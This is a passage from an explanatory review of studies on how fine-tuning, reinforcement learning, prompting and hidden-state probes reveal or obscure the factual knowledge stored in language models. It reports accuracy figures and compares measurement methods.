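Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If fine-tuning stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen.

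A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

The formula gives accuracy as a percentage. K is the fraction of the fine-tuning data that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the data are unknown facts, U rises from 0 to 0.5 as the model learns them, and the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

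Average accuracy understates how much fine-tuning can hurt recall of well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested the model on highly known facts, which the base model had answered correctly with each of the 10 prompts. After 50 passes of fine-tuning only on unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. A tester who saw only the final score would have missed 44% of the facts that the base model knew best.

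The model also got worse at types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning unfamiliar answers to "Where is this place?" could make it worse at answering "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning a general habit of giving answers with no basis in what it knew.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same kind of damage in newer models. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and checked the main results on three others, the largest with 32 billion weights. They continued pretraining the model on biographies of 2,000 invented people and withheld another 1,000 people from it. They then fine-tuned it on questions about people's birth years, death years, majors and universities.

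When all the examples for one of these attributes were about people the model didn't know, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it knew. It also fell, though by less, for the other attributes and for real facts from Wikidata. These drops appeared after only three passes over the data, so stopping training early may not always prevent them. Even a small number of unknown facts did a lot of harm when they were the only examples of their type, but much less when they were mixed with known facts of that type.

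Dang and colleagues traced the damage to attention, the part of each layer that draws information from earlier tokens and gives each one a weight. Fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced the weight on the person's name when the model began its answer, and larger reductions correlated with more errors. This fits the earlier biography experiments. If a model has tied its facts to people's names, it should recall fewer facts when it gives the names less weight.

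To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. The model then made far fewer errors on the affected attribute and on real facts. But on the real facts, attention to names fell even further than without the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues explain the extra fall as a side effect of the penalty, which also reduced attention to names when they fine-tuned a model only on known facts.

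The damage also spread more between questions with similar wording than between questions with similar meaning. After fine-tuning on unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that used almost the same words for a different purpose, but by only 6.7% on tasks that had the same meaning in different words. A tester might therefore reduce this loss by phrasing the test questions differently from the fine-tuning examples, though Dang and colleagues did not test this remedy.

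Damaged recall seems the easiest of the three problems to fix with better fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unknown facts and then finished with a batch of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, the model did almost as well as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in at random worked less well. The final batch also helped with attributes it didn't cover, so the improvement didn't come only from training on particular answers.

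In the experiments with PaLM 2-S, removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage, but accuracy also depended on which known facts remained. Overall accuracy was 40.5% after fine-tuning on highly known facts and 43.6% after fine-tuning on the same number of maybe known facts. Most of the improvement was on test questions about other maybe known facts, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Two testers with the same model and number of examples could therefore get noticeably different results.

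Another remedy is to keep the unknown facts but replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with further training. This is useful for building a reliable assistant, but less so for measuring knowledge. The model answered only 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it must have declined some questions whose answers it could have recalled.

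Choosing better examples also requires testers to know in advance what the model knows, which is what they are trying to find out. Gekhman and colleagues judged what the base model knew by prompting it, so they would have classed a stored fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts.

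## How much of what a model knows goes unused after fine-tuning?

To measure how much knowledge goes unused after fine-tuning, researchers have to test the same model on the same facts twice, once after fine-tuning and once by some other method. The few studies that do this give estimates of the gap that range from almost zero to more than 40 percentage points. Its size depends on the questions, the fine-tuning method and how answers are graded, and some of the largest gaps partly reflect how a model phrases its answers.

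### A test made of facts the model can already supply

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested each model only on facts it could already supply when prompted. They started with about 34,000 facts covering 40 relations, such as where someone studied, from the cloze test that Petroni and colleagues gave BERT. For each relation, they trained a numerical prompt like those Zhong and colleagues used, and kept every fact for which the model ranked the right answer first.

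They then turned these facts into a retrieval task. The model reads a question, such as where Barack Obama graduated from, along with a one-sentence document, and scores the pair. It should score "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard" above the other documents, which have the wrong university, person or relation. Matching words doesn't help, because the wrong documents share as many words with the question as the right one does.

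Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 60% of the facts it already knew and tested it on the other 40%. They repeated this 27 times per model with different random choices, for a total of 1,134 runs. Every model scored well below 100% on the test facts.

Two gaps separate the full list of facts from what a fine-tuned model can use. If *a* is the share of the 34,000 facts that a model can complete, and *d* is its accuracy on the retrieval task, then

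gap 1 = 1 − a

gap 2 = a × (1 − d)

usable knowledge = a × d

Gap 1 is the share of facts the model could not complete, and gap 2 is the share it could complete but failed to use. In a made-up example, a model completes 40% of the facts and correctly answers 75% of the retrieval questions about the facts it completed. Gap 1 is then 60% of all the facts, gap 2 is 10%, and usable knowledge is 30%.

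Larger models could complete more of the facts, but the gap between the facts they could complete and those they could apply after fine-tuning hardly changed. The smallest version of OPT, an open model from Meta, has 125 million weights and could complete 34% of the facts. Only the version with 13 billion weights, about 100 times larger, could apply that many after fine-tuning.

In these experiments, the fine-tuning examples covered the same relations as the test. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned on 60% of the relations and tested on the rest, every model's accuracy dropped significantly. A model fine-tuned on questions about universities might therefore fail on questions about employers, even if it could complete both kinds of fact before fine-tuning. This is a problem for testers because their fine-tuning data can rarely cover every kind of question.

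### Missing access or a missing skill?

Gap 2 may not be entirely knowledge that fine-tuning failed to reach, because the retrieval task requires more than recall. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the layer that produces token probabilities with a randomly initialized layer that produces a single score. Fine-tuning therefore had to teach the models to score documents, a task they had not done in pretraining.

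The test was also harder than the fine-tuning task. Each question came with 12 wrong documents in fine-tuning but more than 300 in the test, and the model failed if it scored any of them above the right one. Even a model with only a 0.1% chance of making this mistake on each wrong document would fail about a quarter of the questions.

The models may also have known less than the first step suggested, because trained prompts can pick up patterns that let a model guess facts as well as recall stored ones. If the models guessed some of the facts they completed, they had no knowledge of those facts for fine-tuning to use.

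However, more practice did not help. Accuracy stayed about the same whether the task used 40% of a model's facts or all of them, and whether the fine-tuning examples included two wrong documents of each kind or ten. A lack of skill would also probably matter less in larger models, yet gap 2 persisted in them. Some of gap 2 is therefore probably a real failure to use stored facts, but its size was measured on one unfamiliar task and is weak evidence of how much an ordinary question-answering test would miss.

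### Lost facts and long answers

Question answering doesn't need a new output layer, so it allows a simpler comparison. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, with answers that included an explanation. The model got slightly better at medicine and much worse at general trivia. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the share of its answers that exactly matched the answer key fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. On a set of facts tested in two formats, its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on open questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions.

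The model seemed to lose a fifth of its trivia after fine-tuning, mostly because it stopped answering briefly. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. In one example, the model began with the right answer and then went on to add an explanation. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90.0% of the 300 answers, so the model still had most of the knowledge.

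*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found a larger gap in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that long answers don't explain. Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA questions and answers, much as Roberts and colleagues had done with T5. The fine-tuned model answered about 26% of the test questions correctly, even when extra words around the answer were allowed. Before fine-tuning, it got 45.2% right when it had to answer immediately and 60.1% when it could reason first. A tester who used Roberts and colleagues' 2020 method would have concluded that the model knew far less than it could show before fine-tuning.

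Ma and Hewitt tried three fine-tuning recipes, which all scored between 25% and 27%. Three recipes are not an exhaustive search, and a model designed to reason before answering may respond badly to training on answers alone.

The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama models on closed-book questions and found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples performed up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240. Snell and colleagues found that more examples helped on tasks such as school maths. A tester who uses one dataset size for everything may therefore underestimate either skills or knowledge.

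### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

If supervised fine-tuning leaves knowledge unused, another kind of training might bring it out. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on factual questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The models had to give a short answer with no reasoning. To keep memorised training facts out of the results, they removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, including 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, which is drawn from people's searches.

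In reinforcement learning, the model generated five answers to each question, and a larger language model scored each one as right (1) or wrong (0). The training method compared each score with the average for that question. If one of the five answers is right, the average is 0.2, so the update makes the right answer more probable and the four wrong ones less probable. If all five are wrong, every score equals the average, and the question has almost no effect on the model.

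The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The "before" model was a version that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions rather than the base model, so the table can't show how much knowledge that earlier tuning had made harder to reach.

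On Natural Questions, a tester using supervised fine-tuning would have got a score 17 points lower than with reinforcement learning. The difference on PopQA was much smaller, at 2 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. PopQA's questions come from database entries, so the same few relations recur in training and testing. This may be why supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well there, and it would fit the drop that Kazemnejad and colleagues saw on unseen relations.

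Larger models benefited about as much as smaller ones. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.6% to 49.6%. It raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version from 25.2% to 41.9%, which is higher than the larger model's accuracy before reinforcement learning.

Part of the advantage seems to come from training a model on answers it wrote itself. Yang and colleagues also repeatedly sampled answers from the latest version of the model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. This raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions to 36.7%, a gain about 40% as large as the one from reinforcement learning. They attribute much of the remaining difference to reinforcement learning also making wrong answers less probable.

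Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, cast doubt on the value of training on wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 obscure facts that it probably never saw in pretraining, then tested it on 208 facts that it probably saw often but had got wrong three times in a row. The test facts involved different relations from the training facts. Reinforcement learning recovered 21 of the 208, repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers recovered 20, and supervised fine-tuning on answers from the dataset recovered 2. If this holds more widely, testers could get most of the benefit without reinforcement learning, as long as they keep collecting fresh answers from the model.

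This comparison puts supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, though. All the training examples were facts the model didn't know, the kind of data that did the most damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. The scoring in reinforcement learning was also lenient. It gave full marks if the right answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could have learned to mention several candidates.

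### Which facts came back

Reinforcement learning mostly recovered facts that the models could already produce some of the time. Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each model got wrong under greedy decoding and sampled 128 answers to each one before training. When 9 to 16 of the samples were right, the trained model went on to answer about 52% of the questions correctly. When at least 65 were right, it answered about 84% correctly. (Greedy decoding can fail even when most samples are right, as in the earlier example of the Boardwalk.)

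Repeated sampling shows the same pattern. After reinforcement learning, the models often did as well with one or two attempts at each question as they had before with 16 or 32. When a question counted as solved if any of 256 attempts was correct (pass@256), the trained models were only slightly ahead. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made existing knowledge easier to produce and added little new knowledge. Without the training, a user would have struggled to benefit from this existing knowledge, because taking the most common of 32 answers improved accuracy only slightly.

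But 256 attempts give a model even more chances to get an answer right by luck than the forty or so prompts that Jiang and colleagues tried on BERT. The similar scores are therefore only moderate evidence that the models had stored the facts before training.

Right answers were also recovered for between 6% and 13% of the questions that had none among the 128 samples. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that some facts were stored but deeply suppressed. That is possible, since a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time has a 28% chance of never giving it in 128 attempts. But some of the recovered answers may be better guesses, and the judge may have wrongly rejected some correct samples. Probing hidden states is another way to look for facts that sampling misses.

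These very hard questions were also the most useful for training. When Yang and colleagues trained only on questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples, they got 83% of the improvement from the full dataset. Training on the same number of questions that the model usually got right gave only 31%. This is the reverse of what happens in supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate an answer whether or not it has any basis for it, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces itself.

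None of the methods helped much with SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of rewards, because a model that is right about 5% of the time rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce. But training on the other datasets, where correct answers were much more common, didn't help with SimpleQA either, so a shortage of rewards can't be the whole explanation. Models of this size may not have stored most of these facts, or the methods Yang and colleagues tried may be unable to retrieve them.

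### Better recall or better phrasing?

Reinforcement learning might have taught the models to phrase their answers better without improving their recall. To see whether the improvement was specific to one dataset, Yang and colleagues trained models on one set of questions and tested them on another, again removing shared facts. Accuracy rose for almost every pair of datasets that didn't involve SimpleQA, so the models had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. They could still have learned a general habit, such as committing to a single name, that would raise scores on any dataset.

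Phrasing inflated the measured improvement. Yang and colleagues had people mark 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. People accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, an increase of 8. The automatic judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones. Its increase was larger, at 14, because it wrongly rejected more of the earlier answers than of the later ones. With samples this small, even the increase of 8 could be due to chance.

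Ma and Hewitt separated phrasing from recall more directly. After reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B's exact matches with the answer key rose by 27.1 points. They also used another language model to extract the main answer from each response, then checked whether it contained the correct one. By this measure, accuracy rose by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, the two increases were 12.2 and 4.2 points. So about two-thirds of the improvement in exact matches came from phrasing. The rest was statistically significant, but it may have come from better reasoning, since this model reasons before it answers.

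The supervised fine-tuning result is also evidence that phrasing doesn't explain the whole gain from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Llama on short answers in the style of the answer key did not improve its accuracy on Natural Questions. Unless that training improved the model's style and damaged its recall by about the same amount, style alone can't account for the 16 points that reinforcement learning added. A reasonable reading is that reinforcement learning improved recall, but by less than the table suggests.

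### Knowledge tests compared with maths

If further training could easily bring out much more knowledge, this should be visible across the thousands of released models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed scores from about 7,000 models. For any given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed after further training, then compared base models with this limit.

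Base models were already close to the estimated limit on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that draws heavily on academic knowledge, but well below it on difficult competition maths and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Among recent models with 13 billion weights, the estimated limit was 94% on the maths problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models still had a clear advantage. Further training has apparently improved maths scores a great deal and knowledge scores much less, although these results can't show whether it taught models the maths or brought out what they already knew.

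The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large improvements that Yang and colleagues found. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU-Pro lets a model recognise an answer it could not have recalled, so a large improvement in recall might not show up there, just as the large drop that Chen and colleagues found hardly showed on multiple-choice questions. Whether testers prompt the base model or fine-tune it may therefore matter little for a multiple-choice knowledge test, but it can change the result a great deal for open questions.

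The limit also depends on which training methods developers have tried, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that a new one could raise it. Most developers train models to follow instructions, solve problems and write code, and few seem to have used reinforcement learning specifically to improve recall. The scores of released models may therefore be poor evidence of how much more knowledge such training could bring out.

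## How much more do probes of a model's internal states find?

With fine-tuning, prompting and repeated sampling, researchers judge a model by its output. A probe instead reads the model's hidden states, where a right answer may be detectable even if the model never writes it. How much more a probe finds depends heavily on the questions. Probes find noticeably more than the model's answers show when it has to supply obscure facts, but almost nothing extra on ordinary multiple-choice knowledge tests.

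Most of this research uses models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. It measures how much these models know without expressing it, but it can't identify which stage of training caused the gap.

### One measure for outputs and hidden states

To compare outputs with hidden states, researchers need a measure that works for both. Accuracy on generated answers won't do, because a probe doesn't generate anything. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues solved this by having every method score the same list of candidate answers. They paired each right answer on the list with each wrong one and counted how many pairs the method put in the right order:

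K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random scores give a K of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing to save computing time. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0 otherwise. If a question has 3 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a method that orders 59 of the 60 pairs correctly has a K of 0.98 and a K* of 0.

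K depends on the scoring method as well as on the model. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method beats every external one:

average K (internal) > highest average K (external) + margin

The margin is meant to rule out differences that could be due to chance. Nobody can try every external method, so Gekhman and colleagues chose three. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This penalises long answers, so the second method takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.36 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "correct"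 when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

For the internal method, Gekhman and colleagues ran each question and candidate answer through the model and trained a linear probe on the hidden state to predict whether the answer was right. They trained one probe for each layer and kept the one that did best on about 200 separate questions.

The model had answered all 2,000 training questions correctly by greedy decoding. Each question supplied two examples, the model's right answer and a wrong answer from random sampling. This pairing matters because in an ordinary mixture, most right answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong answers from questions it doesn't. A probe trained on that mixture could do well by detecting whether the model knew the subject, even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

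### Candidate answers and the Volvo B58

The test's roughly 1,700 questions asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They left out questions about professions, because a model could guess a common one, and about locations, because a city and a country might both be right.

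Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling, for about 5 million answers in total. The wrong candidates were therefore mistakes the model tended to make, which are harder to rank below the right answer than random names would be. For 64% of the questions, the model never produced the answer listed in the database, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

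Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, graded the answers. Gekhman and colleagues estimated from a manual check of 1,080 of its decisions that it was right more than 99% of the time. Exact matching with the database would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's candidate answers included two right ones and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

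| Candidate | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

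Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length also puts "Volvo" below "BMW Group", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) reaches 5/8, ranking "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 8/8.

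In 1,000 samples, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" and mostly wrote "BMW". But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465. If Gekhman and colleagues had used the probe to accept or reject answers, with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and relation, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method in relative terms, as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral.

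P(True) was always the best external method, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Llama was fairly good at recognising right answers when asked to check them, so less of its knowledge counted as hidden. The probe beat Llama's other two external scores by a considerably larger margin. A tester who only reads a model's answers, and never asks it to check a list of candidates, may therefore miss much more than the 14% gap suggests.

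For 56% of the questions, none of a model's 1,000 sampled answers was right. The probe still ranked the right answer first for about one in six of these, which are the 9% of all questions mentioned earlier. That share of all questions fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. These results are evidence of hidden knowledge only if a good ranking by a probe is a sign of knowledge, which other researchers dispute.

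*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a way to look for such facts without reading the model's hidden states. The tester supplies the first token of the right answer and lets the model write the rest. As a control, the tester also tries the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. This method would suit testers who can start a model's answer for it but can't see its internal states.

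### What the gap is worth in answers

A higher K doesn't by itself produce more correct answers, so Gekhman and colleagues tested how much the probe could help in practice by using it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. The table compares the accuracy of this and other ways of choosing.

| How the final answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
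| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's favourite sample | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the right answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| A right answer whenever one was sampled | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over greedy decoding. Choosing the most probable sample, which needs no hidden states, accounts for 1.1 of those points. Accuracy rose further, to 32.0%, only when someone put the right answer on the list of candidate answers. That is realistic if a user has a complete list, such as every company that makes buses, but not if the answer could be any person's name.

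Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least accuracy from the probe, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained the most over greedy decoding. These results can differ because K counts every pair of right and wrong answers, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. A probe can move a right answer past dozens of wrong ones and still leave it in second place. Testers therefore can't use the 40% average to work out how many more questions a model could answer.

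When sampled repeatedly, the models produced a right answer at least once for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked it out for only 23.7% (last row of the table). Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the other right answers may have been guesses, although a better probe might have identified more of them.

### Separate probes for the truth and the model's choice

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) looked for cases where a model's hidden states indicate the right option but the model chooses another. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, taken just before the model answered. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose.

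If a model used everything the knowledge probe could read, the two probes would agree and the knowledge probe would be no more accurate than the model. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the knowledge probe was than the model on some of the tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and engineering | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
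| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, school maths | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, stereotypes about age | +9.3 | +29.3 |

On most of the tests of academic knowledge, the probe found no knowledge that the model's answers hadn't already shown. This fits the finding by Zhang, Jin and colleagues that further training barely raises scores on MMLU-Pro. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who asked about obscure facts and used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. An exam writer's wrong options are probably less likely to mislead the model.

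TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Park and colleagues tested five models on it, and the knowledge probe did much better than all five.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 69.5% | 28.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 21.3 points |
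| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 19.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 points |

One explanation is that the models can tell a popular myth from the truth but tend to repeat the myth. Another is that the probe learned which answers tend to be correct on the test. In BBQ, about half the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the answer key could learn to choose it more often without reading any fact from the model.

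Park and colleagues also tried to make the models use the information that the knowledge probe read. Each probe gives every option a score. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. For example, if the knowledge probe scores four options at 1, 3, 0 and 0, and the prediction probe scores them at 3, 1, 0 and 0, KAPPA alters the hidden state until the prediction probe also gives 1, 3, 0 and 0. The model then continues from the altered state. Two settings control the strength of the change.

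When Park and colleagues applied KAPPA to six layers, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, though its probe had reached 80.1%. When Qwen wrote its own answers, a version of KAPPA that changed one layer raised its TruthfulQA accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% and slightly lowered its maths accuracy.

These experiments show that the hidden states a probe reads can influence the model's choice. They are weaker evidence that the model knew the answers, because KAPPA also passes on anything the probe learned from the answer key. Probes trained on one test usually gave little help on another, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the test. Some did help on similar tests. For example, probes trained on TruthfulQA made Llama's choices on BBQ's age questions agree with the knowledge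 probe 5.7 percentage points more often.

### Rare facts in a model with public training text

When a probe outperforms a model, it would help to know whether the model was trained on text containing the fact. Most developers don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI has done so for its open OLMo 2 models. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of people, places and other subjects appeared in that text. They compared common subjects with rare ones, whose names appeared exactly once.

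Ye and colleagues tested the OLMo models, with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, on four-option multiple-choice questions that another language model wrote from passages in the training text. Each model answered each question 11 times, once by greedy decoding and 10 times by sampling, and they averaged accuracy over all 11 answers.

Ye and colleagues' main result is that the smallest model encodes rare facts with a separability of 84% but expresses them only 54% of the time. These percentages measure different things. The 54% is accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The 84% is the average score a linear probe gave to right answers, so a useless probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also reach 84%. Ye and colleagues say that readers shouldn't compare the absolute values, and they rely mainly on how each measure ranks the conditions.

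*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) has the same problem with medical cases. It reports a 53-point gap between a probe's score of 98.2% for separating dangerous cases from harmless ones and the 45.1% of dangerous cases that the model caught. The probe's score measures how well it ranks cases, while the model's catch rate depends on how readily it raises an alarm, so the gap doesn't measure hidden knowledge.

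Ye and colleagues also used a probe that scores all four options and picks the highest-scoring one, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows how often the models and this probe were right.

| Questions and method | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subjects, model | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Rare subjects, model with five worked examples | 63.3% | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| Rare subjects, probe | 75.7% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
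| Common subjects, model | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Common subjects, probe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 93.0% |

For rare subjects, the probe beat the 7-billion-weight model by 22 points, not the 30 that the headline figures suggest. It beat the middle model by 17 points and the largest by 11. For common subjects, its lead was never more than about 4 points. This pattern fits the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which fine-tuned models did worst on people who appeared in only one text.

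Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows as models grow, but their results with worked examples suggest that the smaller models may just have needed more help with the format. Five examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare subjects by almost 10 points and did nothing for the largest. With the examples, the probe still led by about 12 to 13 points at every model size.

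Some of the probe's remaining lead may come from how Ye and colleagues calculated accuracy. Ten of the model's 11 answers involved random sampling, whereas the probe always picked its top choice. On rare subjects, the smallest model's most common answer made up only 74% of its answers on average, so scoring only that answer might have raised the model's accuracy.

Stored facts probably don't explain the probe's whole lead. Ye and colleagues also asked about events that happened after OLMo 2's release, which the models could not have read about. On questions about current events, the probe scored 20, 12 and 16 points higher than the three models, but on questions from a news quiz it did no better than the models overall. The models' scores on both sets were artificially low, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models could answer without seeing the options.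 Even so, the probe answered about half or more of the current-events questions correctly, twice the rate of blind guessing. It must have used clues other than stored knowledge of the events, and similar clues could have helped it with the rare facts.

For small models, asking the model to check its own answers was a poor substitute for a probe. On rare subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model judged its answers correctly only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The largest model was right 67% of the time. P(True) worked much better for the similarly small models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, but they used it to rank many candidate answers. A model that labels nearly every answer correct can still rank answers well.

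### Further evidence on model size

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) also suggests that a probe's advantage depends on how well a model turns its internal signals into an answer. The study tested whether Qwen3 models could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, so the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 50% by answering "yes" every time.

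The model could partly distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. In random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its preference for "yes" was stronger for the valid one 89% of the time. A probe of its hidden states ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time. The probe's lead shrank from about 8 points in this model to less than 1 point in the version with 8 billion weights. Adjusting the threshold at which the smallest model switched from "no" to "yes" raised its accuracy to 81% without using hidden states.

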